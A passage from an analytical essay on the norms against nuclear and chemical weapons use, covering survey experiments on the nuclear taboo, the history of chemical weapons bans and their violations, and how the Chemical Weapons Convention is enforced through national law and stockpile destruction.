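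*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Texas National Security Review*, used the same story in an online survey of 2,957 American adults in autumn 2024. The survey varied how many American soldiers would die in the ground war. When the story did not mention American deaths, about one person in seven chose the nuclear strike. More than a fifth chose it to save only 100 soldiers, and support kept rising with the number at risk. People who favoured many harsh domestic policies, such as the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as those who favoured the fewest. Differences in support for these policies explained most of the gap between Republicans and Democrats.

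Slovic and colleagues also changed the options partway through. Among people who had seen only the strike that would kill 2 million, 28 percent chose it over the ground war. When the researchers added a strike that would kill 100,000, the share choosing either strike rose to 40 percent. Among people who had started with the smaller strike, only 32 percent chose a nuclear strike once they had the same three options. Some of the people in the first group may have thought 100,000 deaths acceptable and 2 million not, but the eight-point difference between the groups comes from what they had seen first, which should not matter if the norm works as an absolute prohibition.

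Joshua Schwartz of Carnegie Mellon University asked whether people would at least condemn other countries for using nuclear weapons. In the experiments summarized in *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth* (Schwartz 2024), he kept the scenario fixed and changed only the country that launched the strike. Between 37 and 54 percent of respondents supported nuclear use by foreign countries. In the three American experiments and one Indian experiment, support did not differ significantly between a strike by the respondents' own government and one by an ally or partner. Respondents judged other countries more harshly, but they did so for conventional strikes too. Schwartz suggests that people see defending their own group as virtuous, so those who support a nuclear strike may be acting on a moral belief.

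A fourth study, *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin 2026), found much more reluctance to use nuclear weapons. It surveyed 1,046 American adults in January 2023 about a hypothetical war between Japan and both China and Russia. Each person compared ten pairs of possible American strikes on a weapons factory, which varied randomly in weapon, target country, chance of success and number of deaths. The number of deaths affected people's choices most. But even when the stated deaths and chance of success were the same, nuclear weapons were the least popular type, slightly behind biological and chemical weapons. 76 percent of respondents chose a non-nuclear strike with a 65 percent chance of success over a nuclear strike with a 95 percent chance.

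| Study | What the nuclear strike would do | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| *Atomic Aversion* | Kill 25,000, with twice the chance of destroying a terrorist laboratory | 39% |
| Sagan and Valentino | Kill 100,000 and save 20,000 US soldiers | 56% |
| Sagan and Valentino | Kill 2 million and save 20,000 US soldiers | almost half |
| Slovic and colleagues | Kill 100,000 and save 40,000 US soldiers | 50% |
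| Slovic and colleagues | Kill 2 million and save 40,000 US soldiers | 36% |
| Slovic and colleagues | Kill 100,000 and shorten the war, with no US deaths mentioned | 14% |
| Allison and colleagues | Hit a Chinese or Russian factory, compared with a random alternative strike | 33% |

The results differ partly because the scenarios differ. Iran and the terrorists had no nuclear weapons, while China and Russia could retaliate. The word "nuclear" may therefore have made Allison and colleagues' respondents think of nuclear war as well as of a forbidden weapon, which makes the finding weaker evidence of a moral norm than it first appears. Those respondents also had several other weapons to choose from, whereas the only alternative in the Iran scenario was a ground war with heavy casualties. The lower support that Slovic and colleagues found for killing 2 million people may reflect a different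 sample or year.

Together, the experiments rule out a taboo in Tannenwald's strict sense among the American public, but they show that many people remain averse to using nuclear weapons under pressure. In the study by Slovic and colleagues, about 70 percent of all choices were for the ground war, even though the scenario was designed to make the bomb attractive.

The aversion also seems to rest more on prudence than on principle. In a 2025 study, Sagan and Valentino had people read arguments for and against nuclear use together, as they would in a real debate. According to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, warnings that American use would encourage others to use nuclear weapons reduced support, even after people had read a counterargument. Moral and legal arguments had much smaller effects. These results are what we would expect from Paul's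 account of precedent.

### Why leaders may behave differently

In the United States the president, not the public, decides whether to use nuclear weapons, with advisers who know far more than a survey respondent about radiation, escalation and what allies would say. In the stories respondents read, the bomb is certain to end the war and save the soldiers, which no adviser could promise. Someone answering an online survey also will not have to live with having killed 100,000 people.

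Ordinary polls also give a very different picture of public opinion. Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog, in *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, cite a study in which 65 percent of Americans wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons through a treaty. Their own survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries found that many support both nuclear deterrence and disarmament. Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo*, suggest that polls measure people's considered opinions, while the experiments measure their emotional reactions to an emergency. If so, both results can be right, but the experiments are probably the better guide to how the public would behave in a crisis.

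There is less evidence about officials. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of war games that American officials and experts played during the Cold War. He found that the players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, partly because they worried about America's reputation. The games were also hypothetical, but the players were much closer to the people who would have decided whether to use the weapons.

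Public opinion still matters, because leaders have often held back when they expected it to turn against them. Nixon later said that using the bomb in Vietnam would have caused an uproar at home and abroad. General Matthew Ridgway, who had commanded the forces in Korea, thought that using the bomb might leave the United States without friends. Schwartz quotes both and argues that such leaders overestimate the opposition. He may be right about voters today, but we cannot tell from his surveys how people would react to pictures of a real destroyed city, or what voters in Nixon's time would have thought.

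But even a mistaken belief about public opinion can restrain a leader. If Schwartz is right, the norm is strong partly because leaders overestimate how much others have internalized it. Such a norm can last for decades while nobody tests it, then weaken quickly once a leader learns that voters would approve of using nuclear weapons.

### Russian threats since 2022

Three days after invading Ukraine in February 2022, President Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert. That September he said Russia would use all available means to defend its territory, including the Ukrainian land it was annexing. Soon afterwards he remarked that the United States had created a precedent by using nuclear weapons against Japan. In November 2024 he approved a doctrine that widened the conditions for nuclear use.

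Russia also had a reason to use a nuclear weapon in the autumn of 2022, when its army was retreating and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. It did not use one. A taboo may have held it back, but so may the US warning of catastrophic consequences, China's stated opposition to nuclear use, or the fact that a small bomb would have done little against dispersed troops. Only Russian records could show whether Putin seriously considered it, and what stopped him if he did.

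Other governments defended the norm. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India and Russia itself, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons inadmissible. Russian officials have mostly denied making nuclear threats, and by doing so they concede that such threats need an excuse. The norm against use has held up better than the norm against threats, judging by how violators talk about what they do.

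Russian opinion has not shifted much either. Before the invasion, Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco had found that Russians were more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack than a conventional one in a war with NATO. They later repeated the study with a representative Russian sample, and Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication* reports that support for nuclear use against NATO had not changed significantly. Respondents disapproved about as much in a conflict over Crimea as in one over the Baltic states. Smetana and Onderco think Russians may have become more used to the idea of nuclear use but also more afraid of NATO's retaliation, with the two changes cancelling out. In that case, the norm would have weakened, and greater fear of retaliation would have kept support for nuclear use from rising.

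The broadest test so far, *Investigating the strength of the “nuclear taboo” after Russia’s invasion of Ukraine* (2026), repeated selected pre-invasion experiments with 13,200 respondents and compared the results over time. It includes paired experiments in the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India. Repeating the same questions is the right way to look for erosion of the taboo, since a single survey cannot show a trend, but the conference abstract gives no results.

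That limit applies to an Italian survey from January 2025, though it is useful for another reason. Battistelli and Farruggia asked 802 people whether nuclear weapons are fundamentally different and always wrong to use, or merely more powerful and sometimes appropriate. The first answer won by 81 percent to 10. They then asked those who had called nuclear use always wrong for their reasons:

| Main reason for calling nuclear use always wrong | Share |
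|---|---|
| Harm to civilians | 51% |
| Risk of retaliation | 15% |
| Immoral in itself | 12% |
| Harm to the environment | 8% |
| Dangerous precedent | 8% |
| Against international law | 6% |

Even in Italy, where four in five people reject nuclear use in all cases, few of them do so because they regard it as immoral in itself. Most object to its effects, so an argument that a particular bomb would do less harm might persuade them. Younger Italians were also more likely to accept nuclear use in some cases. That could mean the norm is fading as memories of the Cold War disappear, or only that people become more cautious as they get older.

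### A norm without an occupier or an enforced ban

No enforced treaty has banned the use of nuclear weapons in general. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not address their use. In 1961 the United Nations General Assembly declared in a non-binding resolution that using them would violate the UN Charter, but the United States, Britain and France voted against it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said that using them would generally be illegal, but it could not decide whether this applied to a state whose survival was at stake. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has banned their use since 2021, but only for its members, and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

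The norm against using nuclear weapons grew from horror at the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, from campaigns by scientists, survivors and non-nuclear governments, and from the habit of not using the bomb. Persuasion came before any rule, as in Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle. A restraint can therefore take hold among powerful states without an occupier to impose it or inspectors to monitor it. States also cannot hide the use of a nuclear weapon, so this norm avoided the secret cheating that ruined the Versailles clauses.

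Nuclear-armed states have threatened one another with retaliation continuously since the early Cold War, so we cannot conclude that the norm against using nuclear weapons needed no enforcement. Nobody knows how well it would hold without deterrence.

Nuclear-armed states have also given up fairly little under the norm. They have kept their arsenals and war plans, can still benefit from making threats, and have forgone only the use of a weapon that was seldom useful on the battlefield. The objection by Downs and his colleagues applies here, though not completely, because the United States passed up an option in Korea and Vietnam that some of its leaders wanted. A ban on having nuclear weapons would have required much more, and the nuclear powers have never accepted one for themselves.

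The norm developed without a treaty among the nuclear powers, so they have no agreed procedure for responding to a breach. If a state exploded one small nuclear weapon over an empty sea or a remote base in wartime, other governments would have to decide whether the rule still held. Their reaction would probably matter more than the explosion itself, and they have not had to react to such a breach since 1945.

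## Chemical weapons: how the taboo formed and what violations did to it

Governments have had to react to chemical attacks many times. States have used poison gas in war at intervals since 1915, although the first international limits on it are older. This history shows what happens to a norm after states break it, which the nuclear case cannot show.

### A ban on shells that nobody had made

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments agreed not to use projectiles whose purpose was to spread asphyxiating gases, though no such shell existed yet. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, write that delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not think it mattered. The ban applied only in wars between its members and lapsed if a non-member joined the fighting. The American delegation rejected it.

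On 22 April 1915 German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. Germany could claim that it had kept to the wording of the 1899 ban because it had used cylinders instead of shells. It also argued that chlorine was no crueller than blowing men to pieces with artillery. Britain and France condemned the attack but were soon using gas themselves. One British inventor calculated that mass-producing his device would cut the cost of killing Germans to sixteen shillings each, according to *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*. The ban still had some effect. The French at first forbade their gunners to fire shells filled with phosgene, a deadlier gas, and relented only when Verdun seemed about to fall in February 1916, according to Richard Price's *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995). Gas killed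 about 90,000 soldiers in the war, about 1% of the military dead, and did not break the stalemate.

### Accident and "civilized" conduct

Price, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, argues that the ban could easily have ended during the First World War and survived partly by luck. After the war, American and British chemical companies seeking tariffs and army gas departments trying to avoid closure spread lurid stories about new poisons. In March 1921 the New York Times, relying on reports from the US Chemical Warfare Service, ran a headline about a liquid said to kill anyone touched by three drops. Opponents of gas repeated these stories for their own purposes, so almost nobody told the public that the stories were exaggerated. The lobbyists had wanted money, but their stories led to demands for a ban. By 1926 the president of the American Chemical Society was blaming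 public feeling against gas on hysteria and propaganda.

At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised governments to treat gas like any other weapon and ban its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed an absolute ban anyway. The other delegates agreed, partly because they thought they were only restating the 1899 declaration and Article 171 of the Versailles treaty, which had denied poison gas to Germany. The Washington treaty never took effect, but diplomats based the Geneva Protocol of 1925 on its gas clause. Article 171, a disarmament clause that Germany resented and evaded, thus helped other states accept the same rule for themselves.

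The protocol banned the use of gas in war but not its manufacture or storage. Most governments also attached reservations saying that it would not bind them towards a state that broke it first, so in practice they had promised only not to use gas first. The US Senate did not approve the protocol until the 1970s. In the 1926 debate, Senator David Reed objected that the ban would force Americans to blow up or bayonet "the next savage race" they fought, instead of using gas to blind their opponents for an hour and disarm them.

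Reed's phrase points to the other half of Price's argument, which is that European governments had come to treat the laws of war as a mark of membership among "civilized" nations. A state risked its own standing much more by gassing another member than by gassing people whom Europeans considered uncivilized. In the late 1930s other governments ignored reports that Japan was using gas in China. But when there were rumours of gas in the Spanish Civil War in 1936, Britain sent diplomats to investigate and to warn both sides. A lack of deterrence might explain Japan's behaviour just as well, because China could not retaliate in kind. Spain is better evidence for Price, because both sides held back even though, as he and Tannenwald point out, neither faced a serious threat of gas in return.

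### Whether gas was worth using

A simpler explanation is that armies gave up gas because it does not work very well. The historian Bret Devereaux makes this case in *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020). He observes that the countries that have fallen back on chemical weapons lack first-rate militaries. Modern armies win by moving fast, dispersing and coordinating different arms, and gas helps little with that. A mask costing a few hundred dollars protects a soldier well against most gases, whereas only heavy armour stops high explosive. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) similarly notes that states agreed to a full ban only after the major powers had lost interest in the weapons. If this is right, the strongest states gave up little by complying, so their compliance is weak evidence that they have internalized the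 taboo.

Price and Tannenwald reply that soldiers never reached this conclusion. Military staffs often judged gas useful, and the American government acknowledged in the 1920s that it would give up a "material advantage" by abolishing gas warfare. In the Second World War the United States did not gas Japanese troops dug into caves on Pacific islands, where gas would have been very effective. The norm was also part of the reason gas was of little use. Armies that expected never to use gas did not train with it or plan around it, so they had little reason to value it.

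Gas can be useful to a weak army fighting insurgents. *Long Ignored* (Cross, 2017) gives Rhodesia in the 1970s and Syria as examples. *Beyond Obama's Red Lines* (SWP, 2019) reports that military planners in Syria regarded chemical weapons as ordinary battlefield arms, not as a last resort. The utility argument therefore explains who breaks the ban better than why the ban exists. Hughes did not rely on it when he overruled his experts, but the worst breaches have come from governments that had few better weapons for the job, or whose victims had no masks.

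### Ethiopia, Iran and the Kurds

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935 and sprayed mustard gas from aircraft on soldiers and villagers. Both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol. Before the invasion, an Italian newspaper had argued that Ethiopia was unworthy of "the rank of a civilized nation". Italian officials sometimes denied using gas and sometimes excused it as a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities, and the defence ministry did not admit it until 1996. The League of Nations imposed economic sanctions for the invasion, not for the gas. The sanctions excluded oil, and the League lifted them in July 1936, after Italy had won.

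Iraq began using mustard gas against Iranian troops in 1983 and later added nerve agents. United Nations investigators confirmed chemical attacks in 1984, but Iraq did not admit to any until 1988, the last year of the war. Even then, its leaders endorsed the general ban and claimed an exception for a country defending its own territory. Foreign Minister Tariq Aziz told European journalists, "You are living on a civilized continent", using the old European distinction between civilized and uncivilized peoples as an excuse. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed up to 5,000 people. Iraq then refused to let UN experts investigate its attacks on the Kurds.

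Iraq was hardly punished. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons but imposed no sanctions for it, and the Reagan administration, which did not want Iran to win, largely played it down, according to The American Legion's *The World's Red Line*. The UN forced Iraq to give up its chemical weapons only in 1991, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait. An Iraqi court later sentenced Ali Hassan al-Majid, who had commanded the campaign against the Kurds, to death for the Halabja attack, and the government hanged him in 2010.

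Neither Italy nor Iraq, however, argued that gas was a humane or ordinary weapon, as Germany had after Ypres in 1915. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, Germany had disputed the norm's validity, while Iraq disputed only whether it applied to a country in its position.

### A full ban, and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. Its members may not make, keep or use chemical weapons under any circumstances, so they have given up the right to retaliate in kind. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out inspections in member states. The United States had maintained that its use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam was not chemical warfare. The convention settled the old argument about tear gas by banning riot-control agents as a method of warfare, though police may still use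 them. Several Arab governments opposed the convention at first. They objected that other countries, Israel above all, could keep nuclear weapons, but they did not defend chemical weapons.

In August 2013, the Syrian army fired sarin, a nerve agent, into the Damascus suburb of Ghouta and killed hundreds of people. Syria was then one of the few states outside the convention. President Barack Obama had called chemical weapons a red line and threatened air strikes. He dropped the threat when Syria, under a deal with Russia, agreed to join the convention and surrender its stockpile. That autumn, Price (2013) argued that the attack was strengthening the taboo, because both sides in the civil war denied using gas and most of the world was outraged.

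The OPCW verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile, but Bashar al-Assad's government kept using chemical weapons until late in the war (Koblentz 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). According to SWP, researchers had counted 336 chemical strikes by 2019 and attributed about 98 percent to Assad's forces. Assad denied them all. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017 and struck again with Britain and France in April 2018. Western governments imposed sanctions, and in 2021 the members of the convention suspended Syria's vote. Meanwhile, Russia had used its Security Council veto to end the joint UN–OPCW investigation that had been naming those responsible. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) warned that such a weak response was leading to tacit acceptance of chemical weapons.

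Price returned to the question in *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2019) and concluded from the nature of the attacks, other states' reactions and whether institutions still upheld the ban that the norm had not eroded overall. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* questions this kind of optimism, because its supporters thought the norm had survived a cancelled military strike, a deadlocked Security Council and the likelihood that nobody would stand trial. It is hard to say what they would count as damage. Michelle Bentley, in *Syria and the chemical weapons taboo*, goes further and argues that applying the taboo to Syria made the crisis worse. Price seems right about the rest of the world, because very few governments took Syria's example as permission. But Assad joined the treaty under threat and kept breaking it once the threat had passed,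 which is how Hurd would expect a coerced state to behave.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government has been helping inspectors find what he hid. In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that his government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Koblentz reports that the United States, long a major supporter of finding and destroying chemical weapons, has halted its funding for that work.

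### Novichok

In March 2018 Russian military intelligence officers tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former double agent, in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Skripal and his daughter survived. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after her partner found the perfume bottle that had held the poison. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not say who had used it. Russia denied responsibility and suggested that Britain might have staged the attack. More than twenty countries expelled a total of about 150 Russian diplomats, and the United States imposed sanctions. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin must have authorized the operation.

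In November 2019 the convention's members, including Russia, agreed to add Novichok agents to its lists of controlled chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020. That August the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight, and the OPCW later found a nerve agent of the Novichok family in his blood. The European Union put sanctions on six Russian officials and a research institute. Putin denied responsibility and said that if the security services had wanted to kill Navalny, they would have finished the job.

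### Tear gas in Ukraine

Britain and the United States have accused Russia of using riot-control agents in Ukraine, along with chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War (The Moscow Times, 2024). Russian troops allegedly drop gas grenades into trenches and shelters to drive Ukrainian soldiers into the open, then attack them with conventional weapons.

The OPCW has confirmed part of this. In its first report on Ukrainian samples, laboratories found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade and soil from an attack near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024 (OPCW, 2024). The OPCW reported CS in more grenades in February 2025 (OPCW, 2025) and found it again in analyses published that June (OPCW, 2025). The OPCW did not assign blame in any of these reports because Ukraine had asked only for technical help.

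Ukraine's own investigators then concluded that a Russian drone had dropped the Illinka grenade, in a report that Ukraine circulated to all OPCW members in November 2026. The OPCW judged their handling of the evidence consistent with its standards, which is not the same as endorsing their conclusion. Prosecutors also named a Russian colonel, Petr Popov, as a suspect in ordering at least seven such attacks (Meanwhile in Ukraine, *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?*, 2026). Ukraine puts the total at 14,000 cases. On 25 November, 34 countries and the EU demanded that Russia stop using chemical agents (Fenbert, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents*, 2026). Western governments had already sanctioned Russian chemical troops and laboratories.

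Russia's envoy to the OPCW said the Ukrainian report relied on a fabricated Telegram post (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). He has also accused Ukraine of firing chloropicrin munitions in January and April 2026 (Aleshin, 2026, *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия*). The accusation helps Russia only if other governments think chemical weapons are wrong.

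### What a denial is worth

In an interview for BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price says Iraq helped mark its chemical attacks as aberrant by refusing to admit them, even while it was carrying them out. The National Interest's *Chemical Weapons Are Here to Stay. Got a Gas Mask?* instead calls the taboo "a figment of public imagination", because states use the weapons and escape punishment.

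Price is right that denials are evidence, but mostly of what governments expect others to condemn. No government since the 1920s has found it worthwhile to publicly defend lethal gas as a legitimate weapon. But a denial reveals almost nothing about whether the liar has internalized the norm. Denying the attacks was easy for Assad while Russia protected him, and he kept ordering them. Putin's remark about Navalny hardly seems meant to convince anyone, and an assassin who uses a rare Soviet nerve agent may even want people to guess who sent him.

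Denying chemical weapons use is stronger evidence of the taboo when a military gives up more effective weapons to keep the denial plausible. After 2013 Syrian forces relied mainly on chlorine, which is much less deadly than sarin but has so many civilian uses that its presence proves little. The use of tear gas in Ukraine is similarly easy to deny. If commanders choose weaker chemicals so that they can deny using them, the norm limits even people who do not believe in it. But supply could also explain these choices, because Syria had surrendered most of its sarin ingredients and armies can easily obtain tear gas.

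Governments have also reacted differently to different victims. The poisoning of Skripal and his daughter, who both survived, led to one of the largest expulsions of Russian diplomats in history, while the chemical attack that killed thousands in Halabja led to no sanctions. Price's argument about "civilized" conduct would predict this difference, but so would alliance politics, since Western governments in 1988 wanted Iraq to hold off Iran.

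## How commitments are built into law, bureaucracy and military doctrine

When the Second World War began, the main European powers had agreed to limit three ways of fighting. The Geneva Protocol ruled out poison gas. A 1936 agreement signed in London required submarines to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it. No treaty covered the bombing of cities, but on 1 September 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt asked governments not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed on condition that their enemies did the same. By the end of 1940 German submarines were sinking merchant ships without warning, and Britain and Germany were bombing each other's cities. Neither country used gas against the other during the war.

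Legro (1997), in *Which Norms Matter?*, tried to explain why only the limit on gas held. Legro found that the culture of each military organization, meaning its settled beliefs about how to win wars, was a better guide to the outcomes than the strength of the norms. Armed services tended to respect limits on weapons they had little use for and to push against limits on weapons they had planned around. How precise a norm was, how long it had lasted and how widely governments accepted it predicted the outcomes poorly. The submarine rules failed even though they were as clear as the gas ban and more than forty states had accepted them.

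Britain's Royal Air Force had argued since the 1920s that bombing an enemy's industry and morale could win a war. In May 1940 the cabinet let it attack the Ruhr, the day after German aircraft destroyed the centre of Rotterdam. The German air force had trained mainly to support the army, and Hitler at first forbade attacks on London. At sea, Germany was the less restrained. Its submarine commanders had prepared to attack trade and soon pressed for looser rules. The British navy saw submarines as support for the battle fleet, and its submarines kept to the rules until April 1940, months after the Germans had begun to abandon them. The German army relied on rapid advance and had little interest in gas, which contaminates ground the attacker's own troops have to cross.

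The American navy fits this explanation less well. Before the war it also saw submarines mainly as scouts for the battle fleet, yet it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

### Was it fear of retaliation?

The main rival explanation is deterrence. Britain and Germany each had gas and knew that the other did. In July 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London, Winston Churchill told his chiefs of staff to study a gas attack on Germany. They advised against it, partly because Germany could retaliate with gas.

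But both sides bombed cities even though they could expect retaliation for that too, so deterrence alone cannot explain why gas was different. It also does little to explain American restraint against Japan late in the war, when Japan could hardly have retaliated, or German restraint in the spring of 1945, when Germany had little left to lose. Doctrine helps explain both cases, because leaders had reason to fear gas and their generals gave them few reasons to risk using it.

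Neither factor guaranteed restraint, though. In the summer of 1940, Britain planned to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed on its beaches, which would have broken its promise not to use gas first. Germany never invaded, so nobody knows whether Britain would have carried out the plan.

Doctrine is also hard to separate from the norm against using gas, because the norm helped to keep gas out of armies' plans. Doctrine can also strengthen a norm. American air forces committed to precision bombing largely for military reasons, and that commitment may have strengthened the norm against bombing civilians more than the norm had shaped their plans. In either case, a rule is safer when the people who would have to break it have already organized their work without the forbidden weapon. Some treaties require governments to arrange this, since they cannot count on it happening by chance.

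### What the chemical weapons treaty requires at home

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds governments, but companies and chemists make the chemicals, so governments have to turn the ban into national law. OPCW's *Article VII* sets out how they should do this, and other articles add detail.

1. Criminal law. A member must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do, with criminal penalties. The ban must also follow its citizens abroad, as Germany's War Weapons Control Act does.

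2. A National Authority. Each member must choose or create an office to deal with the OPCW and other governments. In the United States this is the State Department, while the Commerce Department handles most of the chemical industry's paperwork.

3. Declarations. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses, while industry often makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities, as the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* explains. National law must make companies report what they do with these chemicals. The government then declares its past and expected activities to the OPCW every year, under rules repeated in the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

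4. Inspections. The law must let OPCW inspectors into the relevant plants and require staff to help them. It must also allow for challenge inspections, which one member can demand at short notice if it suspects another of cheating. No member requested one in the treaty's first quarter-century.

5. Export controls. Members may not send Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside the treaty, apart from narrow exceptions. To export Schedule 3 chemicals there, they need assurances about how the buyer will use them.

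The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) counts how many of the 193 members have reported taking these steps. The "minimum measures" in the table are those that even a country with no declarable chemical plants must adopt.

| Measure | Members in 2013 | Members in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any implementing law | 142 | 166 |
| Law covering all minimum measures | 107 | 130 |
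| Criminal law that covers citizens abroad | 122 | 132 |
| Full reporting rules for Schedule 1 transfers | 103 | 136 |
| Full legal access for inspectors | 95 | 118 |
| National Authority | not given | 192 |

Somalia is the only OPCW member without a National Authority. Twenty-seven members have reported no implementing law, though all of them except Eritrea and Papua New Guinea have told the OPCW of a draft. New rules are also slow to reach national law. Five years after the addition of Novichok agents to Schedule 1 became binding, only 82 members had reported that it applied in their domestic law.

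These figures reflect legal capacity more than belief. Russia's law covers all the minimum measures, although Western governments accuse Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. Kenya, Malawi and Jamaica have no implementing law, but nobody suspects them of using chemical weapons. The figures also rely on governments' own reports. Some members reported less complete laws than in earlier years, which the OPCW partly attributes to poor record-keeping.

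Without a national law against chemical weapons, police may have no clear offence to investigate when a private group orders the ingredients for a nerve agent. But prosecutors can also apply such laws more broadly than intended. American prosecutors used theirs against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had put irritant chemicals on the door, car and letterbox of her husband's lover. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the law did not cover her conduct.

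### How the United States gave up its stockpile

In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah, which turned the public against the chemical weapons programme. On 19 November 1969 Congress passed a law restricting the testing, transport and disposal of these weapons. Six days later President Richard Nixon promised that the United States would never use lethal chemical weapons first. American production had already stopped, but Nixon did not promise to end it for good or to destroy the existing weapons.

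The Army meanwhile lost interest in chemical weapons and in 1973 planned to abolish its Chemical Corps, the branch responsible for gas warfare and protection against it. Then Israel captured Soviet-made equipment in the October 1973 war, and the equipment's built-in protection against gas alarmed American officers. The Army kept the corps and later rebuilt it. As doctrine shifted, the Army again had officers with a professional interest in chemical weapons.

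In the early 1980s the Reagan administration asked for money to make binary weapons, which hold two less toxic chemicals that mix in flight to form a nerve agent. It argued that they would deter the Soviet Union and help in treaty negotiations. Congress refused for several years. In 1983 Vice President George Bush broke tied votes in the Senate in favor of the plan, but the House still blocked it.

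The compromise of November 1985 allowed binary weapons under certain conditions and ordered the military to destroy its older chemical weapons. Production of the binary weapons began in December 1987 and ended in 1990, when Washington and Moscow agreed to stop making chemical weapons. The destruction requirement therefore became law as part of a plan to modernize the arsenal. Many of the old munitions were obsolete and some were leaking, so the military gave up little at first. The United States committed only in 1991, under President Bush, to give up even retaliation in kind once a global ban took effect.

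The destruction law outlasted that bargain because Congress had made it hard to ignore. Under the U.S. Code's *Destruction of existing stockpile of lethal chemical agents and munitions*, the secretary of defense must destroy the stockpile that existed on 8 November 1985 and notify Congress immediately of any expected delay. The law also required the Army to set up an office for the work and gave the programme its own account in the defence budget, so the armed services could not quietly spend the money elsewhere. The health department had to review the plans for risks to the public, and it assigned that review to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

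The first deadline for destroying U.S. chemical weapons was September 1994, but by 1992 Congress had moved it to the end of 2004. The 1994 U.S. Code already allowed a treaty to change the date, and the current Code ties the deadline to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention took effect in 1997 and gave members ten years to finish, with a possible extension to 2012 at the latest. The United States missed that date too, and told the other members that it would finish by 30 September 2023.

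Much of the delay came from a dispute over how to destroy the weapons. The Army wanted to burn them, but people living near the sites feared toxic smoke. In 1996 Congress created a separate programme to develop alternatives, now called Assembled Chemical Weapons Alternatives. The programme took over the last two of the nine sites, at Pueblo in Colorado and Blue Grass in Kentucky, while the Army finished the other seven by January 2012. Citizens' commissions gave residents a formal say. Craig Williams, who headed the Kentucky commission, said in *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei, 2023) that the main challenge was persuading the military to give up incineration, which it had chosen without consulting the public.

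On 7 July 2023, workers at Blue Grass destroyed the last rocket in the US chemical weapons stockpile, which was filled with sarin. The stockpile had once held about 30,600 tons of chemical agents (Vergun, *DOD celebrates safe destruction of its last chemical agents*). In the mid-1980s the Army estimated that destroying it would cost under 2 billion dollars, but the final cost was roughly 40 billion. The OPCW (2023) confirmed that no declared chemical weapons stockpile remained in the world.

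Seven presidents oversaw the destruction of the US chemical weapons stockpile. The Reagan administration developed new chemical weapons, so Biden's *Statement on Completing the Destruction of the United States Chemical Weapons Stockpile* (2023) was too generous in crediting successive administrations with deciding that nobody should develop or use these weapons again. Reagan's successors did not need to be strongly committed to the destruction programme, because stopping it would have meant changing a statute, breaking a treaty and telling people in Kentucky that the nerve gas would stay there. Contractors and local workers also had an interest in continuing it. After the last weapons were gone, the head of the Pueblo commission told Rozei that the plant's closure was now the community's biggest problem.

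### Weapons reviews and military manuals

Destroying a stockpile is expensive, so it is better to stop a forbidden weapon before an army buys it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires members to check, when they study, develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the protocol, but the Pentagon has required such reviews since 1974.

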